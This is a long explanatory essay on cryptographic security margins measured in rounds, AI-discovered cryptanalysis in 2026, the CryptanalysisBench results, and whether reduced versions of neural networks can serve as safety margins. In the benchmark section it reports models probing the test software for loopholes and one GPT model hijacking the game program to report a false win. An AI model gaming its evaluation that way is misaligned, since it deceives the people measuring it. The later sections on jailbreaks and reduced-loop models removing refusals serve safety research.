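Critics of such proposals often cite a saying popularized by Schneier, who had heard that it came from inside the US National Security Agency: "Attacks always get better, they never get worse." Aumasson checked it against the record. He agrees that computers get cheaper and that programmers find faster ways to carry out known attacks, but some attacks got worse when someone showed that they contained mistakes. He also found that a given technique usually improves in small steps, and that large jumps come from new kinds of attack or from easier goals. He expected attacks on modern ciphers to level off once cryptanalysts had done the harder work on differences.

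This expectation turned out to be wrong for seven-round ChaCha. In 2020 he could point to a decade in which refinements of one technique had reduced the attack's complexity by about 13 bits. Since then it has fallen by about another 90 bits. His proposal of eight rounds has held up better, and in his 2025 review he marked it as having passed the test of time.

The record gives his side some support even if an eight-round attack appears. If the new attack started out barely faster than brute force and then improved as much as the seven-round attack has since 2008, it would still take about 2^150 operations. This assumes that the new attack would improve as the old one did, and the sudden drop after 2022 is a reason to doubt that anyone can predict the pace.

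Bernstein, who designed ChaCha, considers eight rounds too risky, according to Aumasson. His caution also shows in his paper on Salsa20, which predicted that future cryptographers would settle on 256-bit keys as comfortable and see 128-bit keys as "uncomfortably risky". Aumasson takes this to be partly a worry about better attacks. On such a view, an attack that takes 2^142 operations removes most of the protection that a 256-bit key should give, even though nobody can run it. Biham's rule from the AES contest, which adds two rounds to the smallest number without an attack, would give ChaCha ten rounds, and Schneier's rule would give it at least 14.

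The disagreement is mainly about which mistake is worse. Using too many rounds wastes a known, modest amount of time and electricity every day. Using too few carries a very small chance of exposing everything people have ever encrypted with the cipher, including old messages that an eavesdropper has stored, and that exposure would be impossible to reverse. Cryptanalysis can't settle how to weigh these mistakes, and Aumasson himself wants experts in risk management to help choose the number of rounds.

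So far, shorter versions have spread mostly where speed matters and no standard prescribes the number of rounds. Aumasson and his co-designers gave the hash function BLAKE3 seven rounds, compared with ten in one version of its predecessor, BLAKE2. According to Aumasson, the file system OpenZFS, the compiler project LLVM and services of the internet company Cloudflare now use BLAKE3. Distinguishers reach 7.5 rounds of the ten-round version of BLAKE2, more than BLAKE3 has, but Aumasson disregards them because they need an astronomical amount of computation and nobody has improved them since 2014.

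According to a reader's comment under Aumasson's review, the most widely used random-number library for Rust uses 12-round ChaCha, Go's newer random-number package uses eight-round ChaCha, and a proposal for JavaScript would use one or the other. But the encryption of internet traffic still uses all 20 rounds, and Aumasson doesn't expect the standards bodies to change that.

### How hard people tried

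Both sides of this dispute treat failed attacks as evidence, and the strength of that evidence depends on how much effort went into the attacks. Suppose a cipher has a 50% chance of having a serious weakness, and the people who studied it had a 90% chance of finding one if it was there. If they found nothing, the probability of a weakness falls to about 9%. If they had only a 10% chance of finding it, the probability falls only to about 47%, even though the measured margin would be the same.

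Aumasson writes that designs like AES and ChaCha have received thousands of hours of scrutiny, most of it unsuccessful and therefore unpublished, so no one can measure the total effort by counting papers. Less prominent ciphers may have received little scrutiny. He mentions that the organizers of two later contests disqualified some entries partly because too few people had analyzed them.

A margin also depends on the methods and tools people had when it was measured, and the tools changed considerably in 2026.

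### AI joins the search

On July 28, 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced an attack on seven-round AES-128 that its AI model Claude Mythos Preview had found. It belongs to the same family as the 2013 attack, which computes forward from the plaintext and backward from the ciphertext and looks for a match in a huge table. The model found a way to avoid one guess among 256 possibilities, along with several smaller savings. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026) compares the two attacks at the same chance of success, about 63%:

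| Attack | Plaintexts needed | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 2^105 | 2^99 |
| With the AI's improvement | 2^105 | 2^89.3 to 2^91.4 |

The new attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the old one, depending on how speed is measured. Both attacks need 2^105 plaintexts, and encrypting them takes 64 times as much work as the old attack's own 2^99 operations. If those encryptions are counted, the AI's improvement reduces the total work by only about 1.5%. Transmitting the data at a terabyte per second would take roughly 20 trillion years.

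As with ChaCha, the bits moved and the rounds did not, though here the loss was only eight to ten bits.

In its first runs, the model concluded that there was nothing to find because AES is the most-studied block cipher. Anthropic's researcher replied that models tend to think such problems are impossible and so don't try. The model then rewrote its own working setup to look for new ideas. When it tried to switch to an easier cipher, the researcher told it to stay with AES. The researcher sent only three substantive prompts during the three-day main search, and none contained any cryptography. The model found the key idea at the end of those three days and took a few more to refine it.

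If the researcher had accepted the model's first answer, the record would have shown that a powerful AI had examined seven-round AES and found nothing. This would have looked like evidence that the cipher was strong, even though the model had hardly searched.

The model wrote about a billion tokens, which cost roughly $100,000. Two researchers who weren't experts in cryptography spent nearly a month checking the attack, much longer than the model took to find it. Nobody can run the full attack, so they tested its parts. According to *An improved attack on 7-round AES*, they carried out the whole procedure on a toy cipher with a 24-bit key. On real seven-round AES they recovered all 50 test keys, but they had to supply the answers to two steps that are too large for any computer. A computer-checked proof covers the central mathematical identity.

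### How cryptographers read the result

Cryptographers mostly reacted calmly. In a message to a cryptography mailing list, *Anthropic A.I. Model Finds Flaws in Tough-to-Crack Encryption Algorithms*, Callas (2026) called the attack "not really a big deal" because it covers a shortened version of the cipher and needs an impossible amount of data. *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (Schneier on Security, 2026) described the results as early but worth watching.

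Green considers the AES attack a modest improvement on the 2013 work, and the less interesting of two results Anthropic announced that day. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results*, he adds that it isn't clear how real the speed-up is, since an attack that exists only on paper may lose some of its advantage once someone works out every detail. He doubts that many more hours of work by AI models will break ciphers like AES, which designers deliberately make hard to untangle. That might take entirely new techniques, and he hasn't seen models show the necessary intuition. He also hopes the same models will help people design stronger ciphers.

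Aumasson found the attack unsurprising, but noteworthy because new results on AES are rare. He suggests that the model's failure to find a stronger attack, or any attack on the full cipher, may matter more. He is confident that language models won't break any established cipher or disprove the conjectures in *Too Much Crypto*. He argues that nearly all attacks on such ciphers are some form of differential cryptanalysis, which people have explored so thoroughly that a model is unlikely to find a new class of attack.

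His argument is plausible for AES, where decades of failed human attempts support it. The model's failure is weaker evidence, because the search lasted about a week, the researcher had directed it at seven rounds, and the model attempted it only after further prompting. The recent history of ChaCha also suggests some caution, because a better way of carrying out a familiar kind of attack was enough to cut the attack's complexity by 35 bits.

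### Less studied designs

If a margin earns trust through the effort spent attacking it, AI should find more weaknesses in designs that fewer people have examined. The other results of 2026 fit this pattern. Anthropic's second main result that July was an attack on HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. HAWK had survived two years of expert review in a NIST contest. Mythos Preview found an attack that roughly halves HAWK's security in bits, in about 60 hours and again at a cost of around $100,000. For the smallest version, the expected work to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38.

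Green points out that the attack needed no new mathematics, only a more thorough use of tools that specialists already knew. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that a separate team attacked HAWK by a different route with OpenAI's GPT-5.6. HAWK's designers withdrew it from the contest the day after Anthropic's announcement. HAWK has no rounds, and its mathematical structure gives an attacker more to exploit than AES does, so effort isn't the only difference between the two.

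LEA, a 24-round ARX cipher for small devices, is a closer comparison. Anthropic reports that the best earlier attack on 13 rounds needed 2^98 pairs of plaintexts and 2^86 operations. Mythos Preview found one that needs fewer than 2^30 plaintexts and recovers a key on a desktop computer within a few hours at most. The full cipher has 11 more rounds than this attack breaks, but anyone who had judged LEA by the number of rounds broken in practice would have had to revise its margin sharply. On Salsa20, which has been studied much more, the model improved existing attacks by a factor of less than ten.

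AI's effect on other ciphers has been uneven. The same model found a practical attack on six of Serpent's 32 rounds, where earlier work needed more than 2^70 pairs of plaintexts. Attacks that beat brute force had already reached nine rounds by 2000, so the new attack changes only the practical margin. In December 2026, EconoTimes' *Meta AI research extends tests of weakened AEGIS-128L cipher* (2026) reported that researchers at Meta had used AI to extend a statistical test of the cipher AEGIS-128L from two rounds to four. The new test takes 65,536 encryptions, whereas the earlier one used every permitted input. AI did increase the number of rounds reached here, but Meta found no weakness in the full cipher. The Chinese AI company MiniMax chose easier targets, publishing AI-discovered attacks on experimental cryptographic schemes in November, according to TechNode's *MiniMax publishes AI-discovered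 cryptographic attacks with papers and code* (2026).

AI can also remove attacks from the record. In June 2026, a team of human researchers proposed an attack on HAWK that would have been much worse for the scheme than Anthropic's, because the computation it required would grow only slowly as the keys got longer. The attack relied on several assumptions that the team had not tested. In *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, Saarinen (2026) describes building much of it with two AI models in two days, using perhaps a few hundred prompts. In a small version of the problem, the step he was testing succeeded in 17 of 2,467 attempts. When he doubled the size, it succeeded in none of 51. He traced the failure to one of the assumptions and concluded that the required computation would grow far too fast for the claim to hold. Cong Ling, a member of the team, later acknowledged that the assumption was invalid.

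## When counting rounds gives the wrong answer

Measuring a security margin in rounds assumes that an extra round never makes a cipher easier to break, and that an attacker has to get through the rounds to do any damage. Cryptographers seldom argue for either assumption. Fluri and colleagues, for example, remark in passing that removing rounds "monotonically weakens the scheme". Both assumptions hold often enough to be useful, but each has published exceptions.

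### Why an extra round usually helps

The first assumption is provable for ciphers in which every round has its own independent key. An attacker who can break nine rounds of such a cipher can also break eight by making up a ninth key, using it to apply a ninth round to all the ciphertext they collect, and running the nine-round attack on the result. Eight rounds therefore can't be harder to break than nine, apart from the small effort of computing the extra round.

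Real ciphers rarely use independent round keys because they would be too long to store and exchange. AES-128 needs 11 round keys of 128 bits each, or 1,408 bits in total, so it derives them all from one 128-bit key using a procedure called the key schedule. The next round key then depends on the same secret as the others, so the attacker can no longer make it up and the proof fails. An extra round will usually still help, but this isn't guaranteed.

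A key schedule can also save the attacker work. *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials* (Biham, Biryukov and Shamir, 2005) cites an attack on 16 rounds of Skipjack, a cipher from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The attack takes 2^34 steps with the real key schedule and 2^49, about 33,000 times as many, if the round keys are independent.

In rare cases an extra round makes a cipher weaker. In *Slide Attacks* (1999), Biryukov and Wagner discuss a hypothetical attempt to strengthen DES by running it for 64 rounds with two alternating keys. They note that with an odd number of rounds, the sequence of keys is the same forwards and backwards, so encrypting a message twice gives back the original. If a 65th round were added, anyone who could get a ciphertext encrypted again could read it.

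### Attacks that ignore the number of rounds

Biryukov and Wagner's slide attack can work however many rounds a cipher has, if the rounds are alike. Their main target was designers' belief that even a weak cipher becomes very strong with enough rounds, which is roughly true against differential cryptanalysis, where each round multiplies the attacker's work. If every round uses the same key, the cipher applies a single function over and over. When one message happens to equal what another becomes after one round, their ciphertexts are also exactly one round apart, whether the cipher has 32 rounds or 32,000. The attacker can work out the key from such a pair by analyzing one weak round.

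The number of messages needed to find a pair depends on the block size. For blocks of n bits it is about 2^(n/2), or fewer if the attacker can choose the messages and the cipher has a suitable structure. Biryukov and Wagner applied the idea to several ciphers:

| Cipher | Rounds | Key length | Messages needed | Work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treyfer | 32 | 64 bits | 2^32 | 2^44 |
| DES with two alternating keys | 64 | 96 bits | 2^33 | 2^33 |
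| Blowfish without its round keys | 16 | 448 bits | 2^27 | 2^27 |

Treyfer was a real proposal for smart cards that fitted into 29 bytes of code. Its designer saved space by using the same key in every round and relied on having many rounds to make attacks impractical. The DES variant has four times as many rounds as DES and a much longer key, yet breaking it takes about eight million times less work than trying every key of ordinary DES.

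A security margin gives no warning of this kind of attack. Once someone notices that the rounds are too similar, the number of rounds attacked jumps straight to the full number, without first rising from 10 to 15 to 20.

The simplest slide attack is easy to prevent by mixing a different constant into each round, as Skipjack does with the round number. But Biryukov and Wagner warned that more elaborate versions would be harder to rule out, and in *Advanced Slide Attacks* (2000) they extended the method to ciphers that cycle through four round keys. They could break another variant of DES with only 128 chosen messages for one key in every 65,536.

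Another attack works against any number of rounds and needs no weakness in the cipher, so only a longer key protects against it. An attacker can do a huge computation once, store part of the results, and use them to find each new key with less work. For Skipjack's 80-bit key, Biham and colleagues put the preparation at 2^80 steps, after which finding each key takes 2^54 steps and 2^54 words of stored results.

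### The same rounds with a different key schedule

AES shows how much the key schedule alone can matter. Biryukov and colleagues explain that all three versions use the same encryption round. AES-256 has 14 rounds and AES-128 has 10, so anyone counting rounds would expect AES-256 to be stronger. In 2003 the NSA approved the two versions with longer keys for top-secret government data.

*Related-key Cryptanalysis of the Full AES-192 and AES-256* (Biryukov and Khovratovich, 2009) describes a related-key attack that breaks all 14 rounds of AES-256 in 2^99.5 operations, whatever the key. According to Biryukov and colleagues, no comparable attack on AES-128 beats trying all 2^128 keys. AES-256 is therefore easier to break than AES-128 for an attacker with related keys, even though it has more rounds and a key twice as long.

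A ten-round version of AES-256 allows a cleaner comparison. It has the same ten rounds as AES-128 but uses the key schedule for 256-bit keys. Dunkelman, in *Key Recovery Attacks of Practical Complexity on AES Variants*, describes a related-key attack that breaks it in only 2^45 operations. He thought the result raised serious concern about the margin of the whole AES family. The best previous attack on the nine-round version needed 2^120 operations, and the new one needed 2^39.

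These attacks have since improved. *Key Structures* (2022) lowers the time to attack the full AES-256 to 2^91. The attack on AES-192 originally took 2^176. *Improved Related-Key Attacks on AES-192* (Mazelet and Naya-Plasencia, 2026) reports that another team cut that time by a factor of 2^52 in 2022, after 13 years without meaningful progress. All of these attacks remain impractical.

Schneier recommended adding rounds as a remedy for the 2009 attacks. Another remedy is to change the key schedule and keep the same number of rounds. A paper announced by the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR notice, 2024) replaces the schedule with a simple rearrangement of the key. With suitable rearrangements, AES-192 and AES-256 can resist full-round boomerang attacks, the type that Biryukov and Khovratovich used. Aumasson notes that the designers of the hash function SHA-0 similarly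 repaired it by changing its operations, without adding rounds.

### One round left

Attacks on Skipjack and on the Japanese cipher MISTY1 both came within one round of the full cipher. The full version of MISTY1 was later broken, but Skipjack's was not.

The NSA kept Skipjack's design secret until June 1998. Within a year, Biham and colleagues had attacked 31 of its 32 rounds, leaving a margin of about 3%. They had found a difference between two messages that can never lead to a certain other difference 24 rounds later. Any key that would make this impossible event happen must be wrong, so the attacker can discard it. The work rises very unevenly with the number of rounds:

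| Rounds of Skipjack | Steps of analysis |
|---|---|
| 25 | 2^27 |
| 26 | 2^49 |
| 28 | 2^77 |
| 29 | 2^77 |
| 30 | 2^77 |
| 31 | 2^78 |
| 32 | No attack of this kind beats brute force (2^80) |

The work hardly changes between 28 and 31 rounds, because the attacker discards about seven keys in eight and then tries the rest one by one, which takes 2^77 encryptions however many rounds there are. At 32 rounds the method stops working, because discarding a wrong key would take at least 2,000 times as much work as testing it. This fits NIST's remark that a cipher could be secure with n rounds and vulnerable with n − 1.

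Skipjack's security also depends on more than its number of rounds. An attack on the first 16 rounds needs 2^17 chosen messages, while an attack on the middle 16 needs only three messages. Skipjack has two types of round, arranged in groups of eight. If the groups had five rounds each, to match the cycle of the key schedule, the impossible pattern would cover 27 rounds instead of 24. Removing just three of the 320 XOR operations, while keeping all 32 rounds, lets an attacker break the cipher in a few seconds on a personal computer.

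Even the number of rounds attacked can be wrong. Other cryptanalysts had reported attacks on 24, 25 and 28 rounds, but in 2001 Louis Granboulan found that the attacks didn't work as described.

MISTY1 has eight rounds and a 128-bit key. Its designer, Mitsuru Matsui, based it on proofs of resistance to differential cryptanalysis and a related method, and it became an international standard. Bar-On (2015), in *Improved Higher-Order Differential Attacks on MISTY1*, wrote that despite extensive efforts, nobody had an attack on the full cipher significantly faster than brute force. The best earlier attack covered seven rounds and four of the five extra mixing layers between and around the rounds. Bar-On reduced the work for that version to 2^100.4. Attacking seven rounds with all five layers took 2^121, so one layer that doesn't count as a round multiplied the work by more than a million.

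Todo broke the full cipher the same year. *Integral Cryptanalysis on Full MISTY1* (Todo, 2016), the longer version of his 2015 paper, describes an attack that takes 2^121 operations and about 75% of all possible message blocks. With 99.6% of the blocks, it takes 2^108.3 operations. Todo calls the attack theoretical and says it doesn't affect practical use. Bar-On and Keller then reduced the work to about 2^70 operations in *A 2^70 attack on the full MISTY1*.

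Todo's attack relies on how a large set of messages behaves as a whole and exploits an unexpected property of one of MISTY1's lookup tables. It didn't contradict the proofs behind the cipher, because they don't cover that kind of behavior. Biham and colleagues had warned about the same gap. Designers often prove that no difference is too likely to survive, but an attack can also use one that never survives.

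Before 2015, MISTY1's margin was 12.5% of its rounds, about four times Skipjack's, yet MISTY1 was the one that was broken. Two ciphers are too few to prove much, but they suggest that small differences between thin margins don't predict which cipher will last. MISTY1's thin margin was still a fair warning, because a new technique only had to extend the attack by one round.

### Cutting rounds inside a larger design

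Kravatte is a keyed function built from the scrambling step of SHA-3, which normally runs for 24 rounds. Its designers deliberately cut this to six rounds in some places and four in others, and aimed for 128 bits of security. Attackers took advantage of the reduction, and Aumasson cites three attacks that beat the 128-bit target. The largest requirement in each attack, whether time, memory or data, is 2^115.3, 2^87 and 2^65.1 respectively.

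Aumasson thinks it's unclear whether these attacks break Kravatte, because time, memory and data are hard to compare. Still, the last figure is far below the 2^80 operations he gives elsewhere as an example of a broken cipher.

The same scrambling step has resisted attacks better in KangarooTwelve, a hash function that runs it for 12 rounds. Its designers called this margin comfortable because the best collision attacks, which find two inputs with the same fingerprint, reached only six rounds. A hash function may have no secret to recover, whereas Kravatte uses a secret key and applies the scrambling step many times, so an attacker can compare many related outputs. A margin measured in one design therefore doesn't carry over to another, even if both use the same rounds.

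### AI models against 191 ciphers and other schemes

The cases so far are well known partly because they are unusual. CryptanalysisBench, a set of tests that Fluri and colleagues published in July 2026, gives a broader view of how cryptographic schemes fail. Its 191 tasks are mostly based on candidates from four NIST contests, and they cover block ciphers, hash functions, digital signatures, and schemes that let two people agree on a secret key. A practical attack was already known for 49 of the tasks. For nearly all of the other 142, Fluri and colleagues could find none, so they also made three reduced variants (easy, medium and hard) of most of these schemes.

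In each task, an AI model receives the scheme's source code and has two hours to write a program that wins a security game, for example by recovering a key or forging a message. A separate program holds the secrets, and the testers run each finished attack against new ones. If the game is to guess which of two messages the scheme encrypted, the attack has to be right in at least 17 of 20 trials. Random guessing would do this about once in 800 attempts. Each model tries every task twice and needs to succeed only once.

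Fluri and colleagues tested five models: three from Anthropic, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and GLM-5.2, whose weights are public. They also gave the strongest, Claude Mythos 5, a second attempt with 16 hours per task:

| Version attacked | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5, 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known practical attack | 65.3% | 73.5% | 75.5% | 75.5% | 85.7% | 95.9% |
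| Easy variant | 14.3% | 22.1% | 17.1% | 19.3% | 35.7% | 48.6% |
| Medium variant | 9.3% | 13.6% | 8.6% | 11.4% | 23.6% | 30.7% |
| Hard variant | 8.5% | 7.0% | 7.7% | 8.5% | 16.9% | 22.5% |
| Full strength | 4.4% | 5.9% | 6.7% | 7.4% | 8.9% | 15.6% |

The results in the first row may come partly from memory, because nearly all of those attacks are old and publicly documented. In the other four rows, success falls as the variants get closer to full strength, which looks like a security margin. Someone might extend this trend to predict how hard the full schemes are to break.

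But the reasons for success change along the way. Fluri and colleagues read the models' records and separated real cryptanalysis, which uses a weakness in the design, from other kinds of success. For Mythos 5 with two hours per task, the percentages correspond to these numbers of schemes:

| Version | Schemes broken | By real cryptanalysis | In other ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy variant | 50 | 38 | 12 |
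| Hard variant | 24 | about 8 | about 16 |
| Full strength | 12 | 2 | 10 |

With more rounds, successes from real cryptanalysis fall steeply, as expected if the extra rounds provide a security margin. Other successes, such as those that exploit programming mistakes, stay roughly level because adding rounds usually doesn't remove the mistakes. These make up most of the successes against full-round schemes, so the trend in the overall success rate is a poor measure of the designs' strength.

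Together the five models broke 14 schemes at full strength within two hours. They broke ten of these through bugs in the code that the designers had submitted. In EMBLEM, for instance, a faulty function fills part of the public key with zeros, and the code for the hash function Twister skips some blocks of the message. They broke two more, LIMA and DAGS, through gaps in the specifications. LIMA's specification never requires the receiver to reject a ciphertext written in a nonstandard form, and all five models exploited this.

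Only two schemes had a flaw in the design itself. One was KINDI, which lets two people agree on a secret key. Its designers left out a standard check to save time and included a proof that the scheme was safe without it. Mythos 5 found an attack that recovers the secret key, which showed that the proof was wrong.

The other was SpoC, which encrypts messages on small devices and detects tampering. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 independently found an attack that recovers its full 128-bit key after only two queries. SpoC's scrambling function has 18 steps, and earlier public work had reached only shortened versions or needed large amounts of data against a smaller version of the scheme. The models' attack works when the message and the accompanying data are both empty. SpoC then skips a scrambling step at the start, which exposes enough for the attacker to run the remaining steps backwards to the key.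 Doubling the 18 steps wouldn't have helped, because the attack doesn't weaken the scrambling and can reverse any number of steps.

With 16 hours per task instead of a shorter run, Mythos 5 broke nine more full-strength schemes, mostly through faulty code. Across the reduced and full versions of the 142 schemes without a known practical attack, 57 tasks went from failure to success. In about 49 of these, Mythos 5 had already found the weakness in the shorter run and only lacked the time to finish the attack.

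When models judged a full-strength scheme secure, most spent their remaining time probing the testing software for loopholes. GPT-5.5 did this most aggressively. The exception was Opus 4.8, which tried a real attack and then conceded. In an earlier version of the benchmark, a GPT model took over the program that ran the games and made it report a false win, which the testers' software accepted.

### Weaknesses that the reduction creates

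Some of the models' successes on the reduced variants exploited weaknesses that the reduction introduced and the full scheme doesn't have. Fluri and colleagues call these scaling artifacts. In one variant of Twister, the script that shortened the hash function also truncated the loop that reads the message. Words near the end no longer affected the result, so two messages that differed only there had the same hash. In a variant of Mersenne-756839, the script shrank one parameter but not the block of memory whose size depends on it.

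Each of the five models had eight or nine successes of this kind, mostly on the easy variants. Mythos 5 broke 61 schemes in at least one version and GLM-5.2 broke only 24, so these artifacts make up a larger share of the weaker model's results.

Removing rounds from AES or ChaCha is well established and carries little risk of such mistakes. Many of the other schemes have no rounds, or cryptanalysts have rarely studied shortened versions of them. Fluri and colleagues asked Opus 4.8 to propose variants of these schemes that would take between 2^30 and 2^80 operations to break. Parameters such as key size and block size often depend on one another, so changing one can make another unsuitable. Checking that a variant has the intended strength is also hard, because nobody knows the best attack on it.

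Biham and colleagues dealt with a similar problem in their work on Skipjack. To search for impossible patterns, they shrank its 64-bit blocks to 12 bits, small enough to encrypt every possible message. This meant replacing the cipher's internal functions with tiny ones, any of which might create a pattern of its own. They therefore repeated the search with several random replacements and kept only the patterns that appeared every time. Those patterns very likely came from the overall structure, which the small version shares with the real cipher. The researchers also used at least three bits per word, because every reversible function on fewer bits is so simple that it would have distorted the results.

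### What a margin covers

A margin in rounds is evidence about attacks that have to work through the cipher one round at a time. It applies to one key schedule and one kind of attacker, and assumes that people implement and use the cipher as its designers intended. Within those limits it is useful, although a new technique can still extend an attack to the full cipher, as happened with MISTY1.

None of the 14 full-strength breaks in CryptanalysisBench fell within those limits, since none required the attacker to defeat a full set of rounds. Cryptographers need other methods for such problems, including analyzing the key schedule separately, proving properties of how a scheme uses its components, and testing the code. These methods can fail too, as KINDI's proof did, and adding rounds doesn't make up for a failure in any of them.

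## What could count as a round in a neural network

Cryptanalysts who judge a full cipher by attacks on shortened versions rely on five premises:

1. The versions form an ordered series, in which each has one more unit of the same thing than the one before.
2. The full version belongs to that series.
3. Strength never falls along the series.
4. Attackers have tried hard to break the versions that remain unbroken.
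5. The failure that matters lies on the series, meaning that an attacker has to get through the units to cause it.

If all five premises hold, the gap between the last broken version and the full one shows how far attacks would have to advance. A cipher built from rounds meets the first two by design. It usually meets the others too, but SpoC failed the last one because the attack on it didn't have to weaken the scrambling steps.

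Nobody appears to have published this inference for AI models, so the comparison has to combine separate work on ciphers, looped networks and attacks on language models.

### Six ways to weaken a model

A neural network has no official equivalent of a round. Researchers have several ways of producing a weaker version of a model, and each holds different things fixed:

| Reduction | What stays the same | What changes |
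|---|---|---|
| Removing layers | The weights of the remaining layers | Which layers run |
| Reading out an answer early | Every weight and the order of the layers | The layer after which the model produces its answer |
| Fewer passes in a looped model | Every weight and the block that repeats | How many times the block runs |
| Smaller models of one family | The general design and much of the training method | The number of weights and all their values |
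| Earlier training checkpoints | The size and design | The values of the weights and the kinds of training so far |
| Less thinking time | Every weight and layer | How much the model writes before it answers |

Removing layers seems the closest equivalent to removing rounds, although the layers of a standard transformer aren't interchangeable. AES rounds differ only slightly, mainly in their round keys, and a designer can run as many as they like. But each layer of a model was trained to work on the output of the layers before it. A model with 32 layers has more than four billion possible subsets of layers, and these have no natural order until someone decides which layers to remove first.

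Reading out an answer early keeps the layers in order, but the model's last step, which turns its internal state into words, was trained only on the state after the final layer. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) tried early readout on an ordinary model in *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*. After three-quarters of its layers, the model solved under 1% of grade-school math problems, compared with 73% at full depth. A safety test at that depth mostly measures a scaling artifact.

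Models of different sizes usually come from separate training runs. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of the model Qwen2.5 with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion weights. These can be ordered by size, but the largest was not made by adding to the middle one. Comparing them is more like comparing several ciphers by the same designers than comparing one cipher with its shortened versions.

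Checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, do come from a single run, but the type of training changes along the way. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested a model called Tulu 3 at four stages of training. It was trained first to predict text, then to imitate good answers, then to favor the better of two answers, and finally to produce answers that earn a reward when they are verifiably correct. The later stages have different goals from the earlier ones, so they can undo some of the model's protection against attacks. In these tests, the model resisted attacks best after the second stage, when it had learned to imitate good answers.

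Thinking time looks more promising, because every extra word of reasoning means running the same network again. But nothing specifies a full amount of thinking the way the AES standard specifies ten rounds. Users and developers can change the limit, and in many models the network's own output determines when the reasoning stops.

### Why a looped model comes closest

A looped model applies the same block of layers repeatedly. *Solve the Loop* (2026) divides such models into an entry block that prepares the input, a block that repeats, and an exit block that produces the probabilities for the next token. If x is the prepared input and h_k is the internal state after k passes, then

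h_{k+1} = f(h_k, x),

where f is the repeated block, with the same weights every time. A round of a cipher has nearly the same form: it takes the current state and a round key, and returns a new state. Some looped models feed in the input again at every pass, much as a cipher mixes in more of the key. The entry and exit blocks resemble the mixing rounds that MARS placed around its core.

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-studied examples, the Ouro models, which were trained to use up to four passes. The researchers scored each model's predictions after every pass, not only the last, so it learned to give an answer at each depth, which an ordinary model does not do. Anyone running Ouro can choose two passes instead of four without changing the weights.

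The versions of a looped model therefore form an ordered series that includes the full model. No other reduction in the table satisfies these two premises so well, but looped models still differ from ciphers in several ways.

The series is usually short. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) describes a model with only two passes, which leaves one shorter version to test. The paper also mentions designs with 4, 16 or more than 30 passes. Each pass adds computation to training that developers could use in other ways, so they choose the number of passes by balancing ability against computation. They don't add a deliberate surplus like a cipher's spare rounds.

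The full version also means something different for a neural network than for a cipher. ChaCha would still encrypt correctly with 40 rounds, but the smaller Ouro model gets worse when it runs beyond the depth it learned to use. Its score on a broad test of knowledge falls from 67% at four passes to 64% at eight.

Very short versions can also fail to produce coherent text. When Azizi and colleagues ran one Ouro model for a single pass, they had to discard more than 60% of its answers to harmful prompts as too garbled to score.

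Looped models don't reliably satisfy the premise that adding rounds never reduces strength, either. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another*, found that extra passes made Ouro safer against plain harmful requests but sometimes less safe against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. The close resemblance to a cipher also isn't entirely reassuring, because slide attacks can break ciphers with identical rounds regardless of how many rounds they have.

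### A layer adds ability as well as protection

The main difference between a round and a layer is that a round only adds protection to a cipher, without making the encrypted message more valuable to an eavesdropper. An extra layer, an extra pass or more training can help a model recognize and refuse a harmful request, but it can also help the model carry the request out.

The two effects are hard to separate because they often rely on the same knowledge. A model needs to know something about dangerous things to avoid them. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who has attacked both ciphers and neural networks, gave an example in a 2025 interview, Cognitive Revolution's *The Adversarial Mind*. He said that a model with no concept of weapons or death would have no reason to refuse if someone gave it instructions for a bomb and asked for help.

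An invented example shows how this affects a safety margin. Let ability be the chance that a model could complete a harmful task if it tried, and let safeguard failure be the chance that its safeguards allow it to try. If the two are independent, the risk is their product:

| Version of the model | Ability | Safeguard failure | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Weak | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
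| Strong | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Full | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

The risk rises, falls and rises again as the versions get stronger. The weakest version almost never refuses, but it is nearly harmless because it can do so little. The second version is the most dangerous of the four, even though its safeguards are better. The full model's risk is more than 70% higher than the third version's, but someone who tested only the three weaker versions might expect it to be lower, because safeguard failure drops from 90% to 10% across those three.

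The risk would have risen from 0.08 to 0.095 even if safeguard failure had stayed at 0.10, so the full model's slightly worse safeguards are only part of the cause. The risk falls from one version to the next only if safeguard failure shrinks by a larger factor than ability grows, and nothing about how models are built guarantees that it will.

The example also shows why a tester has to measure more than refusals. Azizi and colleagues recorded how often a model refused, how often it gave real help with a harmful request, and how well it did math. Halving the number of passes left one Ouro model with 89% of its math accuracy, while the rate of harmful help rose from 3.8% to 20.5%. This shortened model was riskier, as with a cipher, because it kept most of its ability and lost much of its protection. A reduction that also destroyed its ability could have made the model look safer.

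### Deciding when a model is broken

To count broken versions, testers need to agree on what a break is. In CryptanalysisBench, Fluri and colleagues could let a program decide, because an attack either wins a formally defined game or doesn't.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that attacks on language models lack such a definition. Carlini and Florian Tramèr, who both worked on CryptanalysisBench, are co-authors. Their field used to study image classifiers, where researchers could define the task precisely as changing each pixel by no more than a fixed amount to make the classifier give the wrong label. For language models, nobody has a comparable formula for a harmful answer or a natural limit on what an attacker may type. "Any prompt that produces harmful text" is a poor definition of an attack, because it includes asking the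 model to repeat harmful text that the attacker already has.

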